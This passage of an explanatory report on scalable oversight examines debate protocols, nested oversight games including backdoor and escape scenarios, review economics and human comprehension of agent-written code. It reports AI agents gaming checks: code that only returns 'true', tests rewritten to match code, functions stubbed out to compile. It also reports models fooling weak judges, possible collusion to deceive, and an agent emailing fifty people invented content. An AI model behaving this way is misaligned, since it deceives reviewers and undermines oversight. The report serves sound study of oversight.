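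*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates mathematically how much a judge has to read to settle a debate about a computation. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other either accepts the computation or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only that step's location, its result and its two inputs. For a computation with *s* steps, this is at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or yes-or-no pieces of information. A computation of about a million steps needs at most 23 bits, and doubling the number of steps adds one more.

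The proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who never misreads a step. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticizes such results more generally because they describe which problems debate could settle in principle, including some that no known method solves efficiently in every case. A model that seems to solve such problems has probably learned patterns in the cases it meets, so the paper argues that the theory should start from learning.

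Debate works only if the opponent chooses the faulty branch at every step. The table shows the opponent's chance of reaching a single false claim at the bottom of the tree if each choice is right 90% or 99% of the time.

| Levels | Final claims | Steps in the debate | Reaches the fault (90% per step) | Reaches the fault (99% per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4 | 66% | 96% |
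| 6 | 1,000,000 | 6 | 53% | 94% |

The judge must then settle the last claim correctly. If she does so 90% of the time, and the opponent is right 90% of the time at each level, a four-level debate exposes the fault in only 59% of cases. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) account for such mistakes. They depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

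The opponent also has to try to find the fault. The reward for winning is supposed to ensure this, but Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, warn that advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the judge. Even an opponent that does try may miss the same fault the first agent missed if both are copies of one model.

### Experiments with people and models as judges

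Early results on debate were mixed, according to a review in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, one- or two-turn debates between people about questions on stories didn't make judges significantly more accurate. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 study without hidden texts had less consistent results.

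Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suspect that some of the gains with hidden texts came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from the judge getting better at checking it. That would make the results weaker evidence that debate can help people supervise work too difficult for them to understand. But a reviewer who could understand a change and only lacks the time to read it mostly needs to be shown the few relevant lines.

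Most of these studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an answer, often one the experimenters assigned. When the assigned answer is wrong half the time, judges do worse with a consultant than with a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge with a consultant. A developer who asks an agent to explain its own pull request is one example, although the agent isn't normally told to defend a wrong answer. Experiments with assigned answers may therefore make debate look more useful than it would be at work.

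*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. In the main debate condition, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a separate group that questioned a single consultant, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

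The percentages for debate fit a group of 92 people, 38 of whom were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. Guessing would have made about 46 right. The debates corrected some false beliefs, but the judges ended up only slightly better than guessing, and the difference could easily be luck. A company couldn't approve code on that basis, though its judges might do better if each debate ended in something they could look up, like the library version.

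Carro and colleagues also found that judges' confidence helped predict their accuracy. Across two of the debate conditions, the 28% of judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but a team short of reviewers would struggle to assign several to each proposal.

When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

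Elasky and colleagues may have found out why. They asked weaker models to judge whether stronger models' answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles were correct. The model that wrote each answer also acted as its critic, and could agree or disagree with it. In three of the five pairs of models tested, debate improved a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two pairs.

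In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judges checked the answer for themselves far less often once they had a critique to read, much as people check less when they have automatic aids. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But before relying on a critic, a company could cheaply run the same test by measuring whether the critic beats the judge on cases with known answers.

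Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique gave nearly all of the benefit, which helps people who have many proposals to review.

Back-and-forth argument may matter more in training. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. When they trained the same model to criticise solutions as well as write them, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

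Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. That gain is small, but keeping accuracy near its peak is more valuable, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. When the researchers weakened the judge further, adding a round of rebuttal made up for it. However, the experiment had no human judges, and mathematics has much clearer answers than most office work.

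### Overseers weaker than the system they oversee

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and its opponent grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to enforce it, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. An overseer rated *G* beats an opponent rated *H* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)), so an overseer 400 points behind would win one game in eleven.

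A model's rating in a game can rise faster or slower than its general ability, so the researchers fitted a line relating the two for each side in each game. In the debate game, more capable judges won more often, but more capable debaters had almost no advantage. In a game about hidden backdoors in code, the attackers gained more from general ability than the inspectors did. More capable attackers more often produced backdoors that worked, though they didn't hide them any better.

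The researchers used these lines to model nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. The estimated success rates below are for the best number of steps when the total gap in general ability is 400 points.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
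|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a planted flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's higher success rate may be partly due to the game's format, because a judge who picks one of two sides at random is right half the time. The backdoor game is the most similar to reviewing an agent's pull request, and it had one of the lowest success rates. Its programs were single files with fairly obvious backdoors, but the inspectors had no opponent to point out the flaw. Engels and colleagues estimate that all four success rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger.

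### When nobody can find the flaw

The most serious theoretical objection to debate is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano raised and named in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater splits a simple question into many hard subclaims, at least one of which is false. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to say which subclaim is false. In the tree with four levels, an opponent who guessed would find a single false claim once in 10,000 debates. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments emerged in those early experiments without anyone designing them.

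When the work is code, the opponent can sometimes show the failure directly. For example, it can load the order-history page for a customer with 51 orders and show that only 50 appear, so nobody has to find which of 10,000 claims is false. This doesn't help with faults that are hard to reproduce, such as data loss that happens only under heavy traffic.

One reply is to require the coding agent to write out its whole argument in a form that a person could judge, with every plausible objection already answered. An honest agent can then always win the debate with a reasonable amount of work, but it has to fully document how and why each piece of code works. Debate then saves much less effort than it was supposed to.

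Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose prover-estimator debate instead. The prover splits its claim into subclaims as before, but the opponent only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. The prover then has to pick an estimate and show that it is too high or too low. If neither side can find a flaw, the opponent wins, so the prover no longer gains by confusing everybody.

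Some correct arguments also lose under this protocol. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent subclaims to be true. If the opponent gives each a 99% chance, the conclusion has a 37% chance of being true, but at 99.9% each, it has a 90% chance. Nobody can reliably tell 99% from 99.9%, so the protocol rejects arguments that depend on such small differences. A coding agent would do better to supply many overlapping tests, so that its argument can survive doubts about any one of them.

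The guarantee covers arguments that pass this stability condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their main theorem after three of them found a mistake in how an earlier version defined the condition. In an approval step, rejecting a sound change is safer than approving an unsound one, but each rejection adds to the queue or sends the agent back to try again.

### Persuasive debaters and busy judges

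Debate also depends on truth being easier to defend than falsehood. In Kenton and colleagues' first attempts, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. They think training with debate will usually end this way without restrictions on the players. Limits of up to 150 words fixed the problem but sometimes kept the critic from explaining a real fault properly.

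Carro and colleagues saw something similar when they had panels of models discuss a debate before voting. In panels of three copies of the same model, members whose initial belief put them in the minority gave up a correct answer 26% of the time but corrected a false one only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests that, instead of debating, two models that disagree work together to reduce their dispute to a simpler point that a weak judge can check. The paper reports better results than with debate when the judge is much weaker than the models. Their collaboration should give persuasive speakers less of an advantage, but it relies even more on the models' good faith.

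Even a perfect debate takes time to judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) looks for protocols that need few human judgements, and the analysis of a million-step computation counts bits, but neither measures how many minutes a judgement takes. The twenty reviewers have only five minutes for each of their 360 daily changes. A debate as long as Carro and colleagues', at 600 words, takes about three minutes to read. The remaining two minutes might be enough to look up a library version, but not to follow the fifty-first order through the code.

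The team could limit debates to the changes the critic objects to. If it objected to 72 of the 360 changes, reviewers would have 25 minutes for each. But nobody would look at the 288 changes it accepted, so the critic would be a filter with all the weaknesses of any other AI reviewer. Replacing the human judge with a model would remove the time limit, but Carro and colleagues' mixed results with model judges are a reason for caution.

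### Whether AI laboratories use these methods

Bodkin and colleagues write that scalable oversight research has made progress in limited settings, but that no frontier laboratory has been documented using its protocols in production. The second claim is wrong if critique counts as one of these protocols, because by October 2025 OpenAI's AI code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day as well as every internal one. Trębacz and colleagues say that CriticGPT influenced the reviewer's design, though CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment.

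In a talk that November, Trębacz presented the system as "scalable oversight in practice". That description seems fair, because the system comments on code to help a person judge it, at a scale no group of people could match. OpenAI also uses automated checks to grade code during training. It tunes these checks, unlike the deployed reviewer, to catch as many mistakes as possible. Codex's auto-review is a weaker counterexample because it makes the decision for the user instead of helping her make it.

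Bodkin and colleagues seem to be right about debate. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues, who work at a frontier laboratory, described their results as good news about whether debate training is feasible, which suggests that it was still an experiment there. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical and considers it too early to rank oversight methods for agents in production. But laboratories publish little about how they train their models, so one could be using debate or decomposition without saying so.

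## When can changes be applied first and checked afterwards?

All of these methods hold a proposal until a person or a model has checked it. A team can also apply the change first, watch what happens and undo it if something goes wrong.

Wikipedia has for years checked some edits after they appear and others before. On most articles an edit appears as soon as someone saves it, and volunteers and bots patrol the list of recent edits for vandalism. The site keeps every earlier version, so anyone can undo a bad edit with a few clicks. Some language editions have added an approval step. In the German edition, for instance, when a newcomer or someone without an account edits an article, most readers see the last approved version until an experienced editor has checked the new one.

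*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) estimates the effects of holding edits for approval before publication in 17 Wikipedia language editions. The approval step was very effective at keeping poor edits from readers. It had at most moderate effects on how much people contributed and how good their edits were, though it may have discouraged some people without accounts.

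This weakens the common objection that approval drives contributors away. Agents don't get discouraged, so the question for them is whether the protection is worth the reviewers' time. That depends on how much harm a bad change does before somebody undoes it. A wrong date for a battle does almost no harm in an hour, but a false accusation against a living person can do a lot. English Wikipedia holds edits for review only on selected articles, mainly ones with a history of vandalism or similar trouble.

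### Releasing a change to a few people first

Suppose the online shop's new order-history page passes its automatic tests and goes live before anyone has read the code. The team first shows it to 1% of customers, and a monitoring program compares their error rates and loading times with everyone else's. If the numbers look normal, the team shows it to 10% of customers and then to all of them. If they don't, the team switches the new page off, and customers are back on the old one within minutes. A colleague reads the diff some days later, which is deferred review.

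This works well for failures that show up on a dashboard. The missing order wouldn't show up there, because the faulty page loads without an error and faster than the old one. If 10,000 customers open the page each day and 2% of them have more than fifty orders, about two people a day in the 1% group would have an order missing. If neither noticed, which is possible, the team would extend the page to everybody.

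Reviewing a change after it is applied could still find the fault, but it takes as long as reviewing it beforehand. The twenty reviewers who leave 240 changes unread every day gain no reading time by postponing them until Friday, though the changes are applied sooner. The reviewers also feel less pressure to read, since nobody is waiting for them to finish, and a faulty change gets harder to revert as other changes build on it.

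Postponing review therefore reduces the load only if people then read less, such as a random sample of changes or those that monitoring flags. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou (2026) proposes merging routine library updates automatically, spot-checking changes that only reorganise code, and saving careful review for changes that alter behaviour or are hard to roll back. He runs a company that sells merge automation, but reviewing changes carefully when they are hard to roll back is sensible regardless of his commercial interest.

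### When review beforehand is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a change does harm, *q* the share of harmful changes that a reviewer stops, and *L* the loss that a revert can't recover. Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Review beforehand reduces that loss by *p* × *q* × *L*, so it is worthwhile when it costs less than this reduction.

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and costs $30, one change in a thousand does harm, and the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones. Then *L* has to exceed 30 / (0.001 × 0.5), or $60,000. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, *L* has to exceed about $221,000. The other rows below use figures from earlier sections. They are rough because Meta's harmful diffs and the wrong Django patches were different kinds of fault.

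| Review | Chance of harm | Catch rate | Cost | Review pays if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person reads an average change | 0.1% | 50% | $30 | $60,000 |
| Person catches as little as Anthropic's testers | 0.1% | 13.6% | $30 | $221,000 |
| Person reads a change from the riskiest tenth | 0.42% | 50% | $30 | $14,000 |
| AI reviews an average change | 0.1% | 55% | $0.12 | $220 |
| Person reads what the AI reviewer accepted | 0.045% | 50% | $30 | $133,000 |

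AI review is worth doing on almost any change, but it makes a person's review of the same change afterwards less worthwhile, because fewer faults remain. The last row assumes that the person is as good at finding the remaining faults as any others. If those faults are harder to find than average, *L* has to be higher still.

Gradual release reduces *L* directly. If a fault costs $10,000 an hour when every customer has it, and the team needs six hours to notice and revert it, the loss is $60,000, which is the break-even point in the first row. If only 1% of customers have the new version, the loss is $600.

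The rule also shows that deferred review is nearly as good as review beforehand when losses build up slowly compared with the delay. Suppose a fault costs $1,000 a day and would go unnoticed for 30 days without review. Catching it before release saves $30,000, and catching it two days after release still saves $28,000. Deferred review would save nothing if the whole loss came in the first minute.

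*L* is hard to estimate because it is the average loss over all harmful changes, including kinds the team has never seen. If 99 out of 100 harmful changes cost $1,000 each and the hundredth costs $10 million, the average is about $101,000, but a team that has seen only the $1,000 changes would use $1,000 and conclude that review is never worth the money. The team should also add the cost of delay to the $30, and it may value review for other reasons, such as spreading knowledge of the code. A company that could not survive the $10 million loss has reason to pay more to avoid it than the rule suggests.

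### What a revert cannot undo

A revert restores the earlier code, but it doesn't undo everything the faulty code did. If an agent publishes a password, deleting the line leaves the password in the project's history and in every copy other people have made. The team has to replace the password and find out whether anybody used it. If the code paid the wrong supplier, getting the money back depends on the supplier. If the code deleted customers' records, the team needs a backup, and loses whatever customers entered after the last backup was made.

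Messages also can't be recalled once people have read them. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026), a Google engineer describes asking an agent to create a button for a program that sends email. The agent's actions were approved automatically, and it used a built-in browser to click the new button. Nobody had specified an address for the email program, so the agent connected to an old version without safeguards, and fifty colleagues received emails full of invented content.

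Reviewing the finished diff would have been too late, because the agent sent the emails while it was still working. Boonstra then added a permissions check before the agent uses any tool, replaced real names and addresses in templates with placeholders, and removed the old program. Her team still reduces waiting where it can. For example, a reviewer may approve a PR on condition that it passes its tests, which avoids 12-hour delays between time zones.

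Sometimes a team can make an action reversible by delaying its final step. A mail program can hold messages for ten minutes, a database can hide deleted records for a month before erasing them, and a payment system can send the day's transfers in the evening. Meta's RADAR also delays bots' diffs before they land. The delay helps only if a person or program examines what is waiting. For actions that a team can't delay or undo, *L* is often large, and asking for approval first makes more sense than for an ordinary code change.

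### Projects that no longer read every line

StrongDM, a security software company, went furthest by forbidding its AI team to write or review code. The team began in July 2025 with a charter that told people to keep their hands off the code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, the company's chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), recounts that the agents soon took shortcuts. Code that only returns "true" can pass a narrow test without doing the work. An agent could also rewrite a test to match the code when both were stored in the same place.

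The team therefore turned to "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results. Across all observed attempts at the scenarios, the team measures "satisfaction", the share that would probably satisfy the user. It built clones of Slack, Jira, Google Docs and three other services so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to try on the real services.

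Scenarios are harder for an agent to cheat than tests it can edit, but they share some weaknesses with AI review. Even with a satisfaction score of 99.9%, one attempt in a thousand could leak a password. Since the rules forbid handwritten code, agents presumably wrote the clones too, so an agent's misunderstanding of Slack could appear in both the product and the clone.

McCarthy gives no figures on faults or incidents, so outsiders can't tell how well this works. Willison saw a demonstration before the company went public, which confirms that the system exists but not that its software is reliable. The approach may not be cheap, since McCarthy suggests each engineer use at least $1,000 of AI a day, enough to pay for 33 human reviews at $30 each. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that existing regulation isn't ready for software made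 this way, because the method changes who is responsible for what the software does.

A team at OpenAI allowed human review but did not require it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that three engineers, later seven, spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. Their agents produced about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. At 400 lines an hour, reading it all would take about 2,500 hours, nearly all the working time three people have in five months.

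Agents reviewed one another's changes until every AI reviewer approved them. Each agent could also start its own copy of the product, click through it and read its logs. Automatic rules limited which parts of the code could depend on which others. Few checks could block a merge because, as Lopopolo writes, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that having so few blocking checks would be irresponsible in a team that produces less.

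His argument is only half right. When output is high, waiting for review delays more work, but mistakes are no less harmful. Mistakes probably did little harm here because the product was an internal beta with hundreds of users at OpenAI and a few outside testers. The same team with the same output would need more caution if it were running a payment system.

Lopopolo reports that the product "ships, deploys, breaks, and gets fixed", but doesn't say how often it breaks. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code that agents had copied from one place to another. They now have agents look for it and submit small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the program's structure will stay coherent over several years.

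More is known about Bun, a program for running JavaScript that has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, had agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory faults. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published that July, Sumner (2026) says he supervised the whole translation of 535,496 lines himself and merged it after 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The merged change added just over a million lines, which would have taken one person more than a year to read.

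Tests replaced most of the reading. Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a different language from either version of the code, so it worked on both. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he confirmed that the tests were running. Two AI reviewers also examined each piece of new code. They saw only the diff, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

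Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but he also spent much of his time checking whether the reviewers were catching differences. When he found a recurring problem, he changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. For instance, some agents got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

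The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a line that looks the same in both languages, but Rust leaves it out of the version users receive. The version for developers worked, so even a careful person might have missed the difference. Another fault cut the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. An agent had set that limit with a temporary value and left a comment calling it a stand-in, so anyone who read the file would probably have asked about it.

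Bun also merged the Rust version before fully releasing it. At first, Bun's users could get it only as a preview. Claude Code adopted it in June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". In July, Willison inspected his copy of Claude Code and found the Rust version in it. A few weeks of use by so many people should reveal common failures, though not necessarily rare ones.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he had reason to present the project favourably. But he lists its faults, and the result is impressive. The project was an unusually good case for skipping most of the reading, because the old program showed what the new one should do and people had built up its tests over years. A new feature usually has neither advantage.

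### Tests that agents can change

OpenAI's agents wrote the product's tests as well as its code, so the same misunderstanding can appear in both. An agent may also change an old test that fails. A reviewer who relies on tests instead of reading the code should therefore read the tests, or at least any changes to them.

This is much less work when the tests are short and don't change often. A team can keep the important ones where agents can't edit them, as StrongDM often does with its scenarios, and require a person to approve any change to the rest. But a test covers only the cases somebody thought to include. The faulty page passes a test that uses a customer with fifty orders, because the fault appears only with the fifty-first.

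### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof can cover every possible number of orders. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. When Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to read it to know that the theorem follows from Lean's basic assumptions. The team only needs a simple program to check that the proof doesn't use the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap, or add assumptions of its own.

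Machine-checked proofs can save a great deal of reading. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI published 249 pages in August 2026 containing ten results, each with a Lean proof. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the results are true needs to read only the ten statements and the definitions they use. She can't skip those, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a different statement from the one she cares about.

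OpenAI published a much larger collection in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

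The manuscripts without Lean versions are a case of publishing first and checking afterwards. OpenAI keeps the old versions public and records corrections as new ones, so in that sense an error is easy to undo. But other people have to do much of the work of finding errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about those that Lean hasn't checked, which are more than half (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). A company that counts only its own losses in *L* will publish too early, because it leaves out the months that others might spend building on a false result.

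Even a Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying text is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but anyone who took this as a check on the original proof would have been misled.

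Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, a proof announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. For example, one step in the written paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version needs five, so it proves something weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*).

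Whether the mismatch matters depends on what people want to use. Someone who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean version if its statement is right, but anyone reusing a step from the paper has to check that step. *Unit* (2026), which describes another proof checker, suggests giving each step of a written proof a matching, named step in the formal proof, so that readers can at least compare the two.

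Software teams would face the same problem if they asked agents to prove that their code is correct. Suppose an agent proves that the order-history page shows orders in batches of at most fifty, newest first. The proof is valid and nobody needs to read it, but the faulty page still satisfies the statement that was proved. The statement should have required every order to appear in exactly one batch, and the person approving it has to notice that this requirement is missing.

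## What must the person who approves still understand?

Somebody has to know how the order-history page should work to notice that the requirement is missing, even if the shop's checks have caught every fault so far. If the page then fails in a way that the agents can't repair, and nobody at the shop understands the code, nobody can take over or tell whether an agent's explanation of the failure is true. The next set of tests will probably be worse too, because a person will think to try a fifty-first order only if she knows that the page splits orders into batches of fifty.

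One employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* seems to be in this position. On days when everything breaks, the employee said, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Programmers have long relied on code they don't read. Hardly anybody inspects the machine instructions that a compiler produces from a program. The compiler follows published rules, so a programmer who understands her own program can predict what the compiled version will do. An agent, however, fills the gaps in a two-sentence request with guesses that she can't predict from the request. She can safely skip reading the agent's code only if something else, such as Bun's old program and its million checks, specifies what the code must do.

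### How supervisors lose the skill they need

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Bodkin and colleagues cite. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, so the operator does the job by hand only in emergencies, when it is hardest. Skills fade without practice, and someone who rarely controls a process has little chance to learn how it behaves. The first operators to supervise the machine get by on what they learned from doing the work themselves, but later operators lack that experience.

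A developer who wrote code for ten years can draw on that experience when she reviews an agent's diff. Someone who starts now may have to learn mostly by reviewing, and reviewing may be teaching people less. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 50% of 322 respondents said that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed. More respondents agreed (31%) than disagreed (12%) that authors now take comments on their code less personally. Interviewees thought one reason was that authors feel less ownership of code an AI wrote.

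*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help stops programmers from learning. The study recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library that lets a program do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors in code, working out what code does and explaining concepts.

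According to Anthropic, the programmers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points on that 27-point scale. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. However, four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did, so the average may understate the time saved.

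The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. The gap is worrying for approval because a reviewer's main job is to recognise wrong code. However, the researchers hadn't planned this breakdown in advance, and the gap was smallest on reading code, which reviewers also need to do.

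They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
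| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The two people in the last row delegated the writing, as the people in the top row did, but then spent a few minutes questioning the assistant about the result. If their outcome held up in a larger experiment, reviewers could learn a lot by questioning an agent before they approve its work. But two people are far too few to establish that, and everyone chose their own method, so the better programmers may have asked better questions.

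A pilot with 20 people found an even larger gap in quiz scores. Two earlier pilots failed because 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. A company may therefore have trouble getting its developers to code by hand sometimes to keep their skills.

The experiment supports only part of Bainbridge's argument, because it measured what people failed to learn in an hour, not what experienced people forget over years. The participants also had no later use for Trio and were told to finish as fast as possible. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than a chat assistant, because people who use agents do even less of the work themselves. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

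### Who still reads the code at the AI laboratories

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this overstates the gain in productivity, but it also says human code review "has become a new bottleneck". Once Claude's code is as good as people's, the company expects engineers to stop writing code and only review it. They would then be like the later supervisors Bainbridge described, who have never done the work they oversee.

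An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it merges. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its Claude website. The reviewer is useful because people had let all of those bugs through, but it would still have missed about two thirds of them.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has a scale that runs from 0 (no AI involved) to 5 (no person involved). The 26% of research and development work that Claude "leads" is at level 4. That share was below 1% in February 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic has not reached level 5 in any work it measured.

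In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action and blocks about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic checks, and about 50 of them reach a person. Choosing the most worrying cases is sensible at this volume, but reading 50 transcripts a week teaches a person about misbehaving agents without showing them how the other agents' code works.

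Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described steps by which companies adopt AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that he puts Anthropic on the third step, where people manage by exception, and says it is pushing toward the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents itself. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes a check that anybody understands the work.

Two OpenAI researchers are blunter. Selsam, who said he barely looks at raw code, also wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work that models drive. He thinks they increasingly depend on models even to see what is going on. Another researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra, the company's newest model, to read another copy's output. He thought people were still reading the code themselves one or one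 and a half model generations earlier. These two impressions may not describe the whole company, but neither researcher had an obvious reason to make OpenAI look careless.

### When the code shapes the next model

If the shop's page loses an order, the team can revert the change. But a fault in the code that trains or tests an AI model can end up in the model, and reverting the code won't repair the model. Bodkin and colleagues note that the company may have to retrain the model, and may never detect the fault. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model can also come too late, because laboratories use new models internally first.

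The faulty model may then write and review the code for its successor. Anthropic considers it possible that the rare misalignment in today's models (behaviour that departs from what people intend) could compound in this way, "growing more frequent but less understood". Nobody has shown that this is happening, but if it did, laboratory staff who had stopped following the work would find it hard to notice.

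Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed in 2024 that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues argue that a laboratory can follow this rule only if the people who approve understand what they are approving. They add that even researchers who want AI to do AI research with no human inspection admit they don't yet know how to do it safely.

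In *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to define how much understanding is enough. They propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", below which human oversight becomes a formality. They suggest testing people periodically without AI help and having institutions act when people fall short. It is hard to decide where the threshold lies for a particular piece of work, and Bodkin and colleagues say the proposal doesn't specify how a frontier laboratory should apply it.

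### An examination without AI help

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI research. An audit covers a "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. A contribution may span hundreds of commits and many pull requests. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or seem, from the records, to have received little attention.

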